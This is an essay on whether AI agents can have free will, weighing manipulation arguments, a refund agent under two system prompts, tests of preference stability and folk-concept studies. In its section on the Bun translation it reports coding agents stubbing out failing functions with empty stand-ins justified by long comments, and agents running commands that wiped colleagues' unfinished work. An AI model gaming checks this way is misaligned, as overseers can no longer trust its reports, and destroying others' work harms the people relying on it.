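Diana can deduce that the one act she wants will happen, but a developer who trains a model to be helpful can't deduce what it will do about one cracked kettle next March. Some philosophers think it is the manipulator's relation to the act that removes the agent's responsibility. If the maker's intentions matter, a refund agent might, awkwardly, be responsible for the mistakes nobody intended but for none of the good decisions its developer hoped for.

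### How compatibilists answer

McKenna accepts that Pereboom's cases don't differ in any relevant way, but he goes through them in reverse, starting with the ordinary case. In that case, Plum had a normal childhood and can feel remorse, pride and resentment. Someone who is undecided about determinism should also be undecided about whether he is responsible. If the cases don't differ in any relevant way, she should remain undecided about all of them, including the case with the button. McKenna concludes only that Pereboom hasn't shown that the manipulated Plum isn't responsible, not that he is.

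Pereboom replied that people who are undecided needn't stay undecided, and that a clear case should decide the question for them. McKenna concedes that the button case has some force, but he weighs it against other cases. In one, Ann spent part of her childhood watching a parent go through chemotherapy when the treatment was still brutal, and she grew up determined not to squander her life. She didn't choose the experience that gave her this value, and she regards it as a source of her freedom. Most people would probably agree with her, and Pereboom admits that this counts against his view. But nobody set out to shape Ann, so an opponent who cares about the manipulator's intentions can set her case aside.

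Other compatibilists say that whether a choice belongs to an agent depends on how the agent came to have their values. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, discuss two killers invented by Mele. Chuck worked for years to get rid of his reluctance to be cruel. Sally was one of the kindest people alive until psychologists replaced her values with Chuck's while she slept. Both then kill with similar values and abilities to reason, but many people would blame only Chuck. If a freak electromagnetic storm had changed a woman called Natalie in the same way, it would be natural to excuse her too, which suggests that the psychologists' deliberate manipulation isn't what excuses Sally.

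Fischer and Ravizza require agents to take ownership of how they decide, by coming to see themselves as the source of what they do. This may explain the difference between Sally and Ernie. Sally has hardly had time to do this by the afternoon. Ernie has had thirty years, so the requirement gives no reason to exclude him, and Fischer defends his freedom.

A third approach distinguishes shaping an agent's values from overriding its choice. Diana shapes Ernie, but he then makes his choices using his own abilities, whereas scientists who produce Plum's every state may leave him no part in choosing. Buckareff argues in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that such direct control isn't an exercise of the victim's agency at all, free or unfree. Opponents can generally answer replies that rely on a difference between manipulation and ordinary causes by designing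 a new manipulation case without that difference. Ernie is such a case for anyone who relies on overriding, because Diana had finished before he had any abilities to override.

All of this applies to three influences on a language-model agent: its training, its *system prompt* (standing instructions that the company using the model gives it before any customer writes) and a user's instruction.

| Reply | Training | System prompt | User's instruction |
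|---|---|---|---|
| The manipulated agent may be free | The developer's role doesn't settle who owns the choice | The shop's role doesn't settle it | The customer's role doesn't settle it |
| The agent needs the right history | First training erases no earlier values, but retraining an established agent resembles Sally's night | The agent has no time to make new aims its own, unless it keeps memories and works under them for a while | The request leaves the agent's way of deciding as it was |
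| Shaping differs from overriding | Usually shapes | Shapes if it gives aims to apply, overrides if it dictates the answer | Shapes if the agent can weigh the request and refuse, overrides if it must obey |

The history requirement is the hardest to test. A developer can train a model to call its values its own, so the model's saying so is weak evidence that they are. Parents also teach children to see themselves as responsible, but a child spends years finding out what happens when she acts on that teaching.

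A tester can check for overriding more directly. Suppose the system prompt tells the agent to refuse refund claims made after thirty days, and on day 31 a customer reports that her kettle burned her hand. An agent that refuses the refund but alerts the manager is still deciding something itself, whereas one that gives every late claim the same answer, whatever the customer writes, is only passing on the shop's decision. A single refusal wouldn't distinguish the two, since a conscientious clerk might also stick to the rule.

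### One model in two shops

Suppose two shops rent the same model. In the system prompt, one shop tells it to play Poppy, who wants customers to come back. The other tells it to play Mr Grange, who wants to keep losses down. A customer who bought a kettle from each shop sends both the same message, saying that the lid arrived cracked and she has lost the receipt. Poppy approves the refund, and Mr Grange refuses it.

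The model, as a set of *weights* (the numbers it learned in training), didn't make the choice. The weights are the same in both shops, so they can't explain why the answers differ, and stored weights don't compare anything until a computer runs them. They still matter, much as a shared upbringing matters to two sisters who take opposite sides in an argument, because a model with different weights might have approved both claims.

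*One running copy* of the model does make comparisons. Here two copies made two choices, so neither has contradicted herself. They would be separate choosers even if they had everything in common. Todd (2018) imagines a goddess who creates many Ernies whose lives are identical in every detail, and they are still distinct people. The problem with treating the copy as the chooser is that it may exist for only one claim. If Poppy promises a customer a replacement by Friday, the copy that made the promise may have stopped running by that afternoon.

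*The character* lasts longer and gives the most natural explanation, which is that Poppy approved the refund because she wants the customer back. Her goals determine whether a real customer gets her money, and editing them would change the payment. This distinguishes Poppy from a character in a novel, though critics will say that she chooses only in the sense that such a character does, while the author makes the actual choices. The better reason to doubt that Poppy is the chooser is that the model can depart from its role. If it drops her cheerful manner to warn that the kettle is a fire hazard, although nothing in her description would lead her to do so, then something other than Poppy has acted.

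List would choose *the whole system*, because he says free will is a property of the AI system and not of the computer that runs it, just as a person has free will and her brain, considered as an organ, doesn't. This fits the two shops well. Each shop's system consists of a model, a prompt, a memory and a payment tool, and the two systems have different goals. The whole system can also issue a refund, which the weights can't do on their own.

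List's answer becomes harder to apply when copies differ. If the first shop ran 500 copies of Poppy at once and gave them all the kettle claim, 480 might approve it and 20 refuse, because of sampling and what each had read earlier. Either one system has chosen both ways or there are 500 systems, and "the system in its entirety" could mean either. List's comparison with companies helps somewhat. A bank is one agent even though its branches sometimes reach opposite decisions about similar loans. A customer can hold the bank to a promise and still ask the branch manager why she refused. By analogy, copies that share a memory and correct one another's mistakes could reasonably count as one agent, while copies that never exchange information look more like 500 separate agents.

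Someone also has to decide whether the prompt is part of the agent. Delarivière discusses a device in a person's brain that influences her reasons. If we can detach the device, we should assess it separately and not attribute its effects to her, but if nothing could ever separate the two, the combination is the agent. A shop can replace a system prompt in a minute, so by this rule the prompt is outside the agent, like a manager's policy, and two different prompts give the same kind of agent two policies to follow. But Delarivière would also count parts as one agent if they respond to reasons better together than apart. This could make the prompt part of the agent, because without it the model may not favor either loyalty or losses as a shop's priority.

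For the candidate definition, it seems better to count the prompt as part of the agent, because the definition's control condition depends on the agent's goals, and the goals that explain these two decisions are in the prompts. The drawback is that the shop's manager can quickly rewrite some of the agent's goals. An agent that remembers its past decisions might still be the same agent afterward, as Sally was still the same person after her night, but it would be as doubtful as in her case whether its next decision was fully its own.

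### Acting only when prompted

Neither Poppy nor Mr Grange would have done anything if the customer hadn't written. Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that we shouldn't regard AI systems as acting on their own. In a passage List quotes, he describes human–robot collaborations in which humans "initiate, supervise, and manage the agency of their robotic collaborators".

List replies that he attributes free will to a system only while it is in a phase of making choices. Between prompts it is on standby, like a hibernating animal. He thinks some tasks could involve very long phases of choosing, and imagines a military drone that monitors a coastline and responds to threats that nobody defined in advance. He thinks the ability to take initiatives comes in degrees and depends on how complex, flexible and long-term a system's objectives are.

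This seems a good answer to the part about initiating. A barrister takes a case only when someone instructs her, and she still chooses how to argue it. Whether the part about supervising and managing holds depends more on how people use a system than on the system itself. If the shop's manager approves each refund before the money moves, the agent's choice is only a recommendation, and Nyholm's description fits. If the manager reads a weekly summary instead, it fits much less well. The same agent could therefore go from being a junior partner to working largely on its own if the manager switched from approvals to summaries.

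### Whether a model's preferences hold steady

A choice can hardly express an agent's preferences if the agent has none that stay the same when a question is reworded. List considers the worry that language models answer inconsistently when the prompt or the person asking changes, which would suggest that no stable state underlies the answers.

He finds some evidence against this in the case of belief. Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2023 that language models had learned representations of space and time that were robust to changes in the prompt, and that some individual "neurons" reliably encoded coordinates. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that accurate beliefs could help a model predict text, so whether models have them is largely an empirical question. However, a stable representation of a fact, such as Toronto's location, doesn't show that a model has stable preferences.

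Mazeika and colleagues' *Utility Engineering* (2025) reported that the choices of current language models are surprisingly coherent, and more so in larger models. Choices are coherent if they fit together, so that a model that prefers a refund to a voucher and a voucher to an apology also prefers a refund to an apology. But a model's preferences can be coherent without being steady, since it could have one coherent ranking as Poppy and a different one as Mr Grange.

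Averaging can also make an effect of word order look like a preference. Suppose a tester asks a model 200 times whether it would rather give a refund or a voucher, and mentions the refund first in half of the questions. The model picks the refund 80 times out of 100 when it comes first and 30 times out of 100 when it comes second. Overall, it picks the refund 55% of the time, only 5 percentage points above an even split, while moving the refund from first to second lowers its share by 50 points. The order of the options therefore explains these answers much better than a preference for refunds does.

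Instability of that kind counts against the agent meeting the control condition, because its action has changed while its goals haven't. A change between system prompts needn't count against it. If the model picks refunds 90% of the time as Poppy and 15% of the time as Mr Grange, regardless of the order in which the tester mentions the options, the preference is real but belongs to the role. If it picks refunds about 70% of the time in both roles, the preference probably comes from training and belongs to whatever the two agents share.

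Perfect stability wouldn't show that a preference belongs to the agent rather than to its makers. The citizens of Walden Two have very steady preferences because they were thoroughly conditioned. A sudden change also doesn't show that a preference came from someone else. McKenna cites Nomy Arpaly's examples of religious converts and new parents, whose values can change drastically without anyone concluding that they have stopped acting freely.

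A more informative test would give the agent a good reason to change. Suppose a colleague shows Mr Grange that his refusals cost the shop more in lost customers than they save in refunds. The prompt's aim is to keep losses down, so an agent that judges its own decisions by that aim should start approving some of these claims. If it goes on refusing, the tester should check whether it has found a flaw in the figures or has only learned that Mr Grange says no.

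## Applying the definition to people, simple machines and AI agents

Seven cases can show what the four conditions include and exclude. Two are people, the translator who signs her contract and the sleepwalker who carries her neighbour's parcel into the rain. Three are simple machines, namely a thermostat, the noughts-and-crosses program that looks up its moves in a table, and a chess program that searches ahead.

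The last two run on language models. The first, Voyager, was built in 2023 and plays the video game Minecraft. Martela (2025) argues in *Artificial intelligence and free will* that it has a kind of free will. The second is one of the Claude agents that Jarred Sumner used in May 2026 to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026) describes the work in detail in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*.

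The same standard applies to all seven. An option is open if different signals on the system's output lines (for a person, different nerve impulses) would bring it about. The system has control if its ranking of the options governs what it does. The table lists the evidence after each verdict. "Design" means how the system is built, "behaviour" means what it does, especially when circumstances change, and "report" means what it says about itself.

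| Case | Options | Comparison of consequences | Control | Awareness of oneself as the chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | Pass (behaviour) | Pass (behaviour, report) | Pass (behaviour, report) | Pass (behaviour, report) |
| Sleepwalker | Pass (design) | Fail (behaviour) | Fail (behaviour) | Fail (behaviour) |
| Thermostat | Pass (design) | Fail (design) | Fail (design) | Fail (design) |
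| Table-lookup program | Pass (design) | Fail (design) | Fail (design) | Fail (design) |
| Chess program | Pass (design) | Pass (design) | Pass (design) | Fail (design) |
| Voyager | Pass (design) | Not known (report) | Not known (behaviour) | Not known (no test) |
| Claude agent translating Bun | Pass (design) | Not known (behaviour) | Not known (behaviour) | Not known (behaviour) |

A case that fails any part of the definition fails the whole definition. The translator therefore passes, the next four cases fail, and it is not yet clear whether the two language-model agents pass.

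The options column doesn't distinguish between the cases, since even a thermostat jammed in the "off" position would pass. The thermostat and the chess program fail List's stricter, psychological reading of "option," however.

The thermostat's fail on control is debatable. In a room at 19 degrees, turning the dial from 18 to 21 switches the heating on, and warming the sensor by hand switches it off again, so the heating depends on something like a goal and something like a belief. The thermostat fails on control only because it doesn't rank anything. An assessor who counts the dial setting as a goal could change the fail to a pass, but the thermostat would still fail on comparison.

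### Why McCarthy and List disagree about chess

McCarthy and List could agree about every line of the chess program's code and still disagree about whether it has free will. McCarthy gives it a little because it compares the consequences of its moves, while List gives it none because treating it as a choice-maker does not clearly improve our explanation of it.

List argues that we don't, because we can redescribe the program. Each arrangement of the board is a state, and a fixed function takes each state to the next one. This description mentions no options and no goals. But anyone who wants to use the function has to write it down, perhaps like this:

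$$f(s) = T(s, m^*), \qquad m^* = \arg\max_{m \in M(s)} V(T(s, m))$$

Here *M(s)* is the set of legal moves in position *s*, *T(s, m)* is the position after move *m*, *V* is the score the program gives a position after searching ahead, and *m\** is the move with the highest score. The right-hand side contains a set of moves, the result of each move and a ranking of the results, so it is McCarthy's *Choose* in different symbols.

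List acknowledges in a footnote that if we need the program's scoring rule to define the function, one might argue that we have not really eliminated choice from the description. A table can replace the rule for noughts and crosses, but a table for full chess is infeasible.

Everything a computer runs is arithmetic at some level, including the systems that List thinks might have free will. So he could not dismiss the formula just because it is arithmetic and "the best move" is our name for the largest number. Those systems differ from the formula in being too complex for anyone to explain in practice without treating them as agents. When Dennett proposed complexity as a requirement, McCarthy rejected it. He wanted to find the simplest system with free will, and thought greedy John might be about as simple as possible.

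The two standards can also disagree in the other direction. Imagine a factory controller with millions of tangled rules, none of which works out the consequences of an action. If engineers could make sense of it only by asking what it was trying to achieve, List would have a reason to say that it chooses, and McCarthy would not. If the engineers later found a good mechanical explanation, List would lose that reason. He could say that the controller had not changed, because he treats a successful explanation only as an indicator of agency.

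The table follows McCarthy on comparison, because the candidate definition asks whether the system compares consequences and the program's code answers that question.

The chess program fails on awareness because it doesn't represent the difference between a move that it has to make and one that somebody else has to make. Its search does distinguish White's moves from Black's, taking the highest score where its own side moves and the lowest where the opponent does, so in a sense it represents some future choices as its own. But if someone gives it a position from a stranger's game, it runs the same search and returns the same move.

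### Voyager and an imaginary drone

Martela examines language-model agents that set their own goals, break them into plans and adjust their tactics as they get feedback. He judges them by List's three conditions, using Dennett's method of asking what we must assume about a system to understand and predict it.

Suppose Voyager sets out to make a stone pickaxe, writes a short program to do it, and corrects the program when it fails. Asking what Voyager is trying to make is a better way to predict what it will do next than tracing billions of numbers through the model. Explaining its behavior by its goal treats Voyager as an intentional agent. It also assumes that Voyager could have pursued something else, and that its intention to make the pickaxe guides what it does.

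Martela's second example is Spitenik, a fictional killer drone with the cognitive functions of today's unmanned aircraft. In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he says both agents "seem to meet all three conditions". He told ZME Science that if something meets all three, "we can't but conclude that it has free will".

He calls this *functional free will*, meaning that we have to attribute free will to the agent to understand and predict it. He contrasts it with *physical free will*, in which an agent's intentions would alter chains of physical causes. He doesn't claim that Voyager or Spitenik has physical free will, or that either is conscious.

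List reached a broadly similar view but dislikes the distinction between functional and physical free will. He worries that "functional free will" sounds like a lesser form of the real thing, and would simply say "free will". He thinks free will exists only at the level of agents, so physical free will is not a superior kind that Voyager lacks. In his own paper he is more cautious, setting out the criteria without claiming that any current system meets them.

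Spitenik is a fictional drone with whatever abilities its author gives it, so it cannot fail a test or add evidence about real machines. It can only show what the conditions would imply if such a drone existed. That leaves Voyager as the only real system, though according to Aalto University, Martela says the results apply broadly to current agents of this kind.

Even for Voyager, being able to usefully explain its behavior in terms of goals does not show that it compared the pickaxe with anything else. The language model has presumably read many Minecraft guides that recommend making a stone pickaxe early, and it may have produced the usual next step. A tester could make stone tools break after one use and tell Voyager about the change. If Voyager kept making stone pickaxes, it would probably be following the guides. If it switched to something more useful, and did so across many such changes,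 that would be much stronger evidence that it meets the comparison criterion.

Martela's conclusion is consistent with the last column of the table because List's checklist does not require awareness. Voyager could have free will by that checklist without meeting the candidate definition.

### Porter's moral dilemmas

Porter (2024) had already tried an experiment in *Moral Agency in Silico*. The preprint requires a language model to weigh outcomes against its values, keep its decisions consistent with those values, adjust its decisions to new information, and experience *cognitive dissonance*, which Porter defines as psychological discomfort at one's own inconsistencies.

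Porter gave language models moral dilemmas at temperature 0, then added complications such as a personal relationship or social pressure. He reports that the models adjusted their choices in response to new information and inconsistencies, and concludes that they show features of moral agency that fit his definition of free will.

The temperature setting is a sensible precaution because it means that a changed answer results from the changed prompt and not from chance. The requirements are weaker. The second favours a model that sticks to its decision and the third favours one that changes it, so almost any answer can count as a success unless the tester says beforehand which complications should matter. Porter says his hypothesis would fail if the decisions never changed. A model that gave in to anyone who pressed it would avoid that failure, although giving in to social pressure often means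 that one's values are not in control.

The fourth requirement includes a feeling of discomfort, but Porter says in the same preprint that language models lack consciousness. Porter would have to explain how something without consciousness can feel discomfort. Otherwise, the requirement amounts to noticing and removing a contradiction, which a simple program that checks arguments for consistency could do.

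### The agents that translated Bun

Bun contained 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner estimates that a small team would have needed a year to rewrite it. He used about 50 automated workflows over 11 days, with up to 64 Claude agents working at once. In a typical workflow, one agent wrote code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. Sumner's account is detailed, but it isn't independent because he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in 2025.

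Sumner made the largest decisions himself. He picked Rust, decided to translate everything at once, and required the result to resemble the original closely. He also tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outside analysis of the project's history, traces 88 of the recorded changes to his own computer and counts each as a human decision. This count understates his part, because a single edit to a workflow could change what dozens of agents did.

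An individual agent still had choices to make, such as how to express a particular Zig function in Rust. While the agents were first translating the files, Sumner barred them from running the compiler because it was too slow. An agent therefore could not try two versions and keep the one that compiled. Any comparison of versions took place in its reasoning, which Sumner's account does not include, so the table entry is "not known".

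One incident looks like a test of control. Sumner wanted every part of the program to compile. When some functions wouldn't, the agents began replacing them with empty stand-ins and writing long comments to justify their workarounds. He added a rule that code needing a paragraph of justification was wrong, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

Sumner gave this rule to the agents that reviewed the code, so the change doesn't suggest that the instructions of the agents that wrote it governed their choices. The writers may have kept producing stand-ins for a while, with the reviewers rejecting them, or the rejections may have changed what the writers did. To find out, a tester would have to change one group's instructions at a time and look at the code before anyone reviewed it.

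Another incident bears on awareness. About two minutes into the full translation, one agent ran a command that set aside everyone's unfinished changes in their shared folder. Another agent restored a set of changes, and then a command wiped unfinished work altogether. The agents behaved as if the whole folder were theirs to manage, which might mean that they didn't represent which decisions were theirs. But a new employee who didn't know that colleagues were using the same folder might do the same.

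Sumner had the workflow changed to forbid those commands, and the work resumed. That doesn't settle the question either, because an agent can obey a ban without knowing whose files the ban protects. A better test would be to tell the agent which files belong to whom, leave the commands available, and see whether it uses them only on its own files.

### Farnsworth's stricter test

Farnsworth (2017), in *Can a Robot Have Free Will?*, adds a condition to the four used here, and every machine in the table would fail it. He says that free will requires a self, and that a system has one only if it is *organisationally closed*, which roughly means that it makes its own parts and they depend on the whole. A bacterium qualifies because it builds itself from raw materials. The Mars Rover doesn't, because people gathered its materials, assembled it and programmed its goals. Farnsworth adds that the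 rover and its design team together seem to meet the condition. By the same reasoning, the Claude agents might qualify only in combination with Sumner and everyone else who made and ran them.

His remaining requirements are closer to the candidate definition. More than one option must have some probability of happening, and the system must choose among them by an internal process that isn't merely random. It must use a model of itself to predict the result of each option, and rank the results by a goal it generated itself.

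For what Farnsworth calls deep free will, a system also needs at least two levels of choice, so that it can choose some of the goals that guide its other choices. A bacterium's system for finding glucose has one level, because the bacterium swims towards more glucose using fixed settings for when to swim and how long to tumble. If the bacterium could adjust those settings according to a plan of its own, the system would have two. Farnsworth thinks most or all vertebrates probably have two levels.

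Farnsworth's requirements change several verdicts. The chess program no longer passes on control, because its programmer supplied the goal. Voyager and the Claude agent go from "not known" to "fail", and no result from the tests suggested above could change that. A dog, however, could qualify without representing a decision as its own. Farnsworth would need a further rule about particular actions to say that the sleepwalker didn't move the parcel freely, because his requirements describe kinds of system and she is the same organism asleep as awake.

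Closure is also hard to apply strictly to people. A woman with a pacemaker depends on a factory-made part, but this doesn't make her less free. Farnsworth could answer that the pacemaker doesn't set her goals. But he concedes that no agent chooses its highest goal, which has to come from natural selection, design or chance. If a person's inherited goal can be her own, he needs a reason why a goal supplied by a programmer can never be the machine's own. His reason is that living things construct themselves, though he allows that a robot might one day do so too. But self-construction seems to have more to do with where an agent came from than with how it makes a choice.

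### Mistakes an assessor can make

The easiest mistake is to treat an agent's report of how it chose as proof that it chose that way. Suppose an assessor gives Voyager a pass on comparison because it wrote that a stone pickaxe would be more efficient. If that sentence is the only evidence, the assessor has tested only Voyager's ability to write it. People's reports can mislead in the same way. The sleepwalker might explain the next morning that she was keeping the parcel safe, and people readily give reasons for choices they never made.

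An assessor can also describe a system in human terms before testing whether those terms apply. Sumner writes that the Claude that wrote the code "wants the code to get accepted", while the reviewing Claude wants to find problems. This is useful advice for organising the work, but it assumes the goals that a test of control is supposed to reveal. Put more plainly, an agent that can see its own earlier reasoning may miss faults that another agent catches if the second agent sees only the changed code and is told to assume the code is wrong.

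We can detect this mistake by rewriting the evidence in plain terms and checking whether it still supports the verdict. Porter's cognitive dissonance does poorly on this test. In plain terms, the evidence is that the model's second answer contradicted its first, and its third removed the contradiction. That may be a good result, but it doesn't show the discomfort that cognitive dissonance involves.

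The hardest mistake to notice in one's own work is changing the standard after seeing the result. Someone might count looking ahead as comparison until the chess program meets that condition, then decide that real comparison has to be conscious. Someone eager to credit AI agents with free will might drop the awareness condition after finding no evidence that Voyager meets it. In both cases, the person would have judged the same evidence differently if it had come from another system.

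The table is open to this objection. The translator passes on behaviour and report. Voyager also behaves sensibly and explains itself, but it gets "not known" for comparison. We have much more experience of how people respond when circumstances change, so we have good reason to expect that news of the publisher's bankruptcy would stop the translator from signing. If Voyager passed tests with a comparable range of changes, it should get the same verdict. An assessor can avoid shifting the standard by writing down, before the test, which results would count as a pass and which as a fail.

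### What a pass licenses

If a later coding agent passes all four conditions, then on List's view we can explain its behaviour in terms of the options it had, what it believed and what it was trying to do. Passing isn't enough to justify blaming the agent, because List treats free will as a descriptive notion and moral responsibility as a normative one, and he says that responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thought. Dennett ties the two together, holding that the varieties of free will worth wanting are the ones that support moral responsibility.

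This disagreement affects what counts as evidence. Nobody would hold a chess program responsible for humiliating a beginner. If free will brings responsibility with it, that is a reason to deny that the program has free will. On List's view it is not, and we have to look at how best to explain the program's moves. Dennett's view explains why people care whether they have free will, but List's deals better with young children, who plainly make choices long before anyone would hold them legally responsible.

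McCarthy also separates free will from praise and blame, which he says require more structure than his simple theory contains, such as a distinction between good and bad actions. Blaming people also involves human peculiarities that a robot need not share. A court may excuse a man with schizophrenia who kills someone he imagines to be a CIA agent, but nobody has much reason to build a robot that could have schizophrenia. McCarthy points out that an older legal test of insanity was whether the accused was unable to understand the nature and consequences of his acts, which is close to McCarthy's own test for free will. The comparison supports treating free will as a minimum requirement for blame. McCarthy is unsure whether all praise of robots is artificial, though he notes that one might praise a robot simply to get it to do more of the same.

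Martela agrees that free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. Aalto University, however, suggests in its statement that responsibility may move from the developer to the agent. That doesn't follow from meeting one necessary condition. It also fits awkwardly with Martela's advice that developers should learn enough moral philosophy to give their systems a moral compass from the start. If the translated Bun crashes, its users can reasonably complain to Sumner, who decided to release it. Learning that his agents had passed all four tests might help him correct them, but it would not excuse him.

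## Whether the ordinary concept of free will already covers artificial agents

Suppose a future coding agent passes all four tests, and a user who has read the results says, "Fine, but that isn't free will." She may doubt the results, or she may accept them but think the definition leaves out something she has always meant by the term.

### Bridges, ventilators and viruses

In the simplest case, a concept applies to a new kind of object without changing. The first steel bridge was a bridge because it carried people across a gap, so nobody had to reconsider the word.

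Ventilators, by contrast, led doctors and legislators to make the concept of death more precise. For most of history, a person's breathing, heartbeat and brain function all stopped within minutes of each other, so it hardly mattered which of them "death" referred to. A ventilator can keep the heart beating after the brain has permanently stopped working, so doctors and legislators had to decide whether such a patient was dead.

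Computer viruses and flu viruses both copy themselves using their host's machinery, so a definition based on copying would cover both. But the first computer virus was not a new disease for doctors to treat. The word "virus" had acquired a second meaning, and using the copying definition in a hospital would replace the concept that doctors need.

"Free will" could mean any of these things. In people, the ability to choose comes with feelings, a living body and a childhood, so most speakers have never had to say which one they mean.

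To find out, we could tell people that a machine has options, compares the consequences of each, acts on the comparison and knows that the decision is its own, then ask whether it has free will. If the candidate definition describes their concept, they should say yes unless they doubt one of those four facts. If their concept is unsettled, they should disagree with one another, and small changes in the description should change their answers. If the definition replaces their concept, they should accept all four facts, still say no, and name another requirement that they would also apply to people. A requirement they applied only to machines might reflect prejudice.

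### What people say free will is

In *From Uncaused Will to Conscious Choice* (2010), Monroe and Malle asked people to define free will. In a second study, they confronted people with a neuroscientific claim that free will is an illusion. Participants could easily have replied that the will stands outside the chain of physical causes, but Monroe and Malle found no evidence that people assumed this or believed in a mind separate from the body. They found that the core of people's concept of free will was a choice that fulfils one's desires and is free from internal and external constraints.

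That is close to the options and control conditions. It leaves out comparing consequences and awareness of oneself as the chooser, but people asked to define something often omit what they take for granted. Someone explaining what a chair is will probably not mention that it is solid. People who have only met choosers with feelings might not mention feelings either.

Lam and Yeung (2025), in *Folk Conceptions of Free Will*, reviewed 36 studies published between 2008 and 2020, with 10,176 participants. They found that people, especially educated Americans, share much the same core concept of free will, which is the ability to choose in line with one's goals and desires, without coercion and reasonably free from constraints. The results were inconclusive on whether free will also requires consciousness, a non-physical mind or the absence of determinism.

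### Souls and the capacity to choose

Monroe, Dillon and Malle compared two possible requirements in 2014 by describing characters who broke rules. According to Brown University (2014), 197 online volunteers each read about one of five characters: an ordinary human, a man whose thoughts could not control his actions, a cyborg with a human brain in a mechanical body, an artificial intelligence in a human body, or an advanced robot. They rated how much blame the character deserved for seven offences, then judged its capacities.

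Volunteers generally thought that both humans had souls but that only the ordinary one had free will. They credited the cyborg with free will but generally thought it had no soul. They blamed the ordinary human and the cyborg most.

A second experiment, with 124 new volunteers, used four characters to cover every combination of having a soul and being able to choose. The ordinary human had both, the man without self-control had only a soul, the cyborg could only choose, and the robot had neither. Monroe reports in *Free will without metaphysics*, published in In-Mind, that judgments about a character's capacity for choice accounted for 41% of the variation in judgments about its free will and 52% of the variation in blame. Judgments about souls and uncaused causes accounted for 7% and none, even though 68% of the volunteers in the second experiment believed in souls.

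These results are good evidence that people can attribute free will to an agent without thinking it has a soul. They are weaker evidence about machines. The cyborg could choose and had no soul, but it had a human brain and so presumably human feelings. The robot in the second experiment could not choose. Since none of the four characters had the ability to choose but lacked feelings, the results don't settle whether the ordinary concept of free will requires feelings.

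Malle thinks people could come to see a robot as free if they believed it could make independent, intentional choices. If he is right, the ordinary concept of free will already covers such a robot, much as the word "bridge" already covered the first steel bridge. Testing his prediction would require a robot that participants believe can make such choices.

Wisniewski, Deutschländer and Haynes (2019), in *Free will beliefs are better predicted by dualism than determinism beliefs*, seem to point the other way. Their survey of 1,800 people in the United States and Singapore linked belief in free will to belief in a non-physical mind. Both findings can be true because they concern different questions. A person might believe that humanity has free will because she believes in souls, yet consider only whether a thief could have chosen otherwise when judging that particular thief. Monroe, Brady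 and Malle (2016) suggest that people's judgments of an immoral act depend on the agent's capacity for choice but not on a general belief in free will.

The volunteers in the 2014 study also cared whether a character was free from the control of others, which the candidate definition does not require. The shop's refund agent could meet all four conditions even if its manager can rewrite its goals at any time. So the definition may have missed freedom from others' control as well as felt experience.

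### Determinism, and who is in control

Monroe and Malle's participants did not bring up indeterminism, but researchers who describe determinism to people and ask about it often get a different result. Carstensen (2021) concluded from two experiments in *Freedom and Chance* that people ordinarily think free will is incompatible with determinism but compatible with chance. Physicalists, who believe that everything is physical, at first seemed to have a different concept from dualists, who believe in a separate mind. This difference came from a tendency to misunderstand determinism as meaning that a person's thoughts have no effect on what she does. After Carstensen corrected for this, both groups still thought that determinism rules out free will. According to the title of a 2025 paper by Carstensen and three colleagues, dualists and physicalists agree on this point.

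Björnsson and Shepherd (2020), in *Determinism and attributions of consciousness*, asked this question about machines. In their largest study, they analysed answers from 300 people, who each read about humanoid machines that behave almost exactly like human beings. In one version, the same inputs always produce the same behaviour, and in another they can produce different behaviour. Two further versions varied whether the scientists who built the machines could predict and steer them. The table shows average agreement with three statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

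| The humanoids are | They deliberate and make choices | They have free will | They are conscious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 2.33 | 1.96 | 3.08 |
| Indeterministic | 4.06 | 3.38 | 3.71 |
| Controllable | 3.59 | 2.91 | 3.56 |
| Uncontrollable | 4.26 | 3.90 | 3.38 |

All four averages for free will are below the midpoint of 4. But participants who read about deterministic machines mostly denied that the machines made choices, rather than granting that they did and denying only free will. On McCarthy and Hayes's account, a deterministic machine has options, so these participants either misunderstood the machine or used a stricter sense of "open".

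In the last two rows, participants rated uncontrollable machines about one point higher on free will than controllable ones, but not significantly higher on consciousness. People's views about a machine's free will can therefore change without their views about its consciousness changing.

It isn't clear how firmly people hold these opinions. Anyone who applied them consistently would have to say that a language-model agent has more free will whenever an operator raises its temperature, and many people would probably reconsider if they saw this. In a May 2025 reply to The Experimental Philosophy Blog's *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, Sam Murray reported that he, Thomas Nadelhoffer and Elise Dykhuis had found that participants tend to answer questions about determinism inconsistently.

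### Robots that feel

To test whether people deny that machines are free because machines lack feelings, researchers need to compare machines that differ only in whether they feel. Joshua Shepherd came close in 2015 with Sal, a humanoid robot that finds a wallet and either steals or returns it. People tended to judge Sal free and responsible if they read that robots like Sal feel pain, experience emotions, see colours and consciously deliberate, but not if they read that such robots do none of this. However, the second description also rules out conscious deliberation, so some readers may have concluded that Sal did not weigh up what to do, in which case Sal would also fail the comparison condition.

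Nahmias, Allen and Loveall built on Shepherd's work with two studies in *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*. In the first, they analysed answers from 324 students. Some read about robots that yell when a car door shuts on a hand, put on gloves in the snow and hesitate between two boxes of cereal. Others read about humans doing the same things. Students rated the robots lower than the humans on free will, responsibility, feeling and ability to reason. On average, they placed the robots near the middle of each scale, which suggests uncertainty more than firm denial. It made no difference whether the robots had learned their behaviour or programmers had supplied it all in advance.

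In the second study, 278 students read either that the robots really felt pain and emotions or that they only appeared to. The second group also read that the robots processed information and carried out all the same behaviour in the same ways. This is a better test than Sal, and it seems to have worked, because the two groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought the robots could reason and reflect. Students attributed slightly more free will to the robots with feelings (*p* = .05), but not significantly more moral responsibility.

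The effect on free will was small. We can calculate the share of the variation that the description explains from the reported statistics:

$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{F}{F + df} = \frac{3.89}{3.89 + 274} \approx 0.014$$

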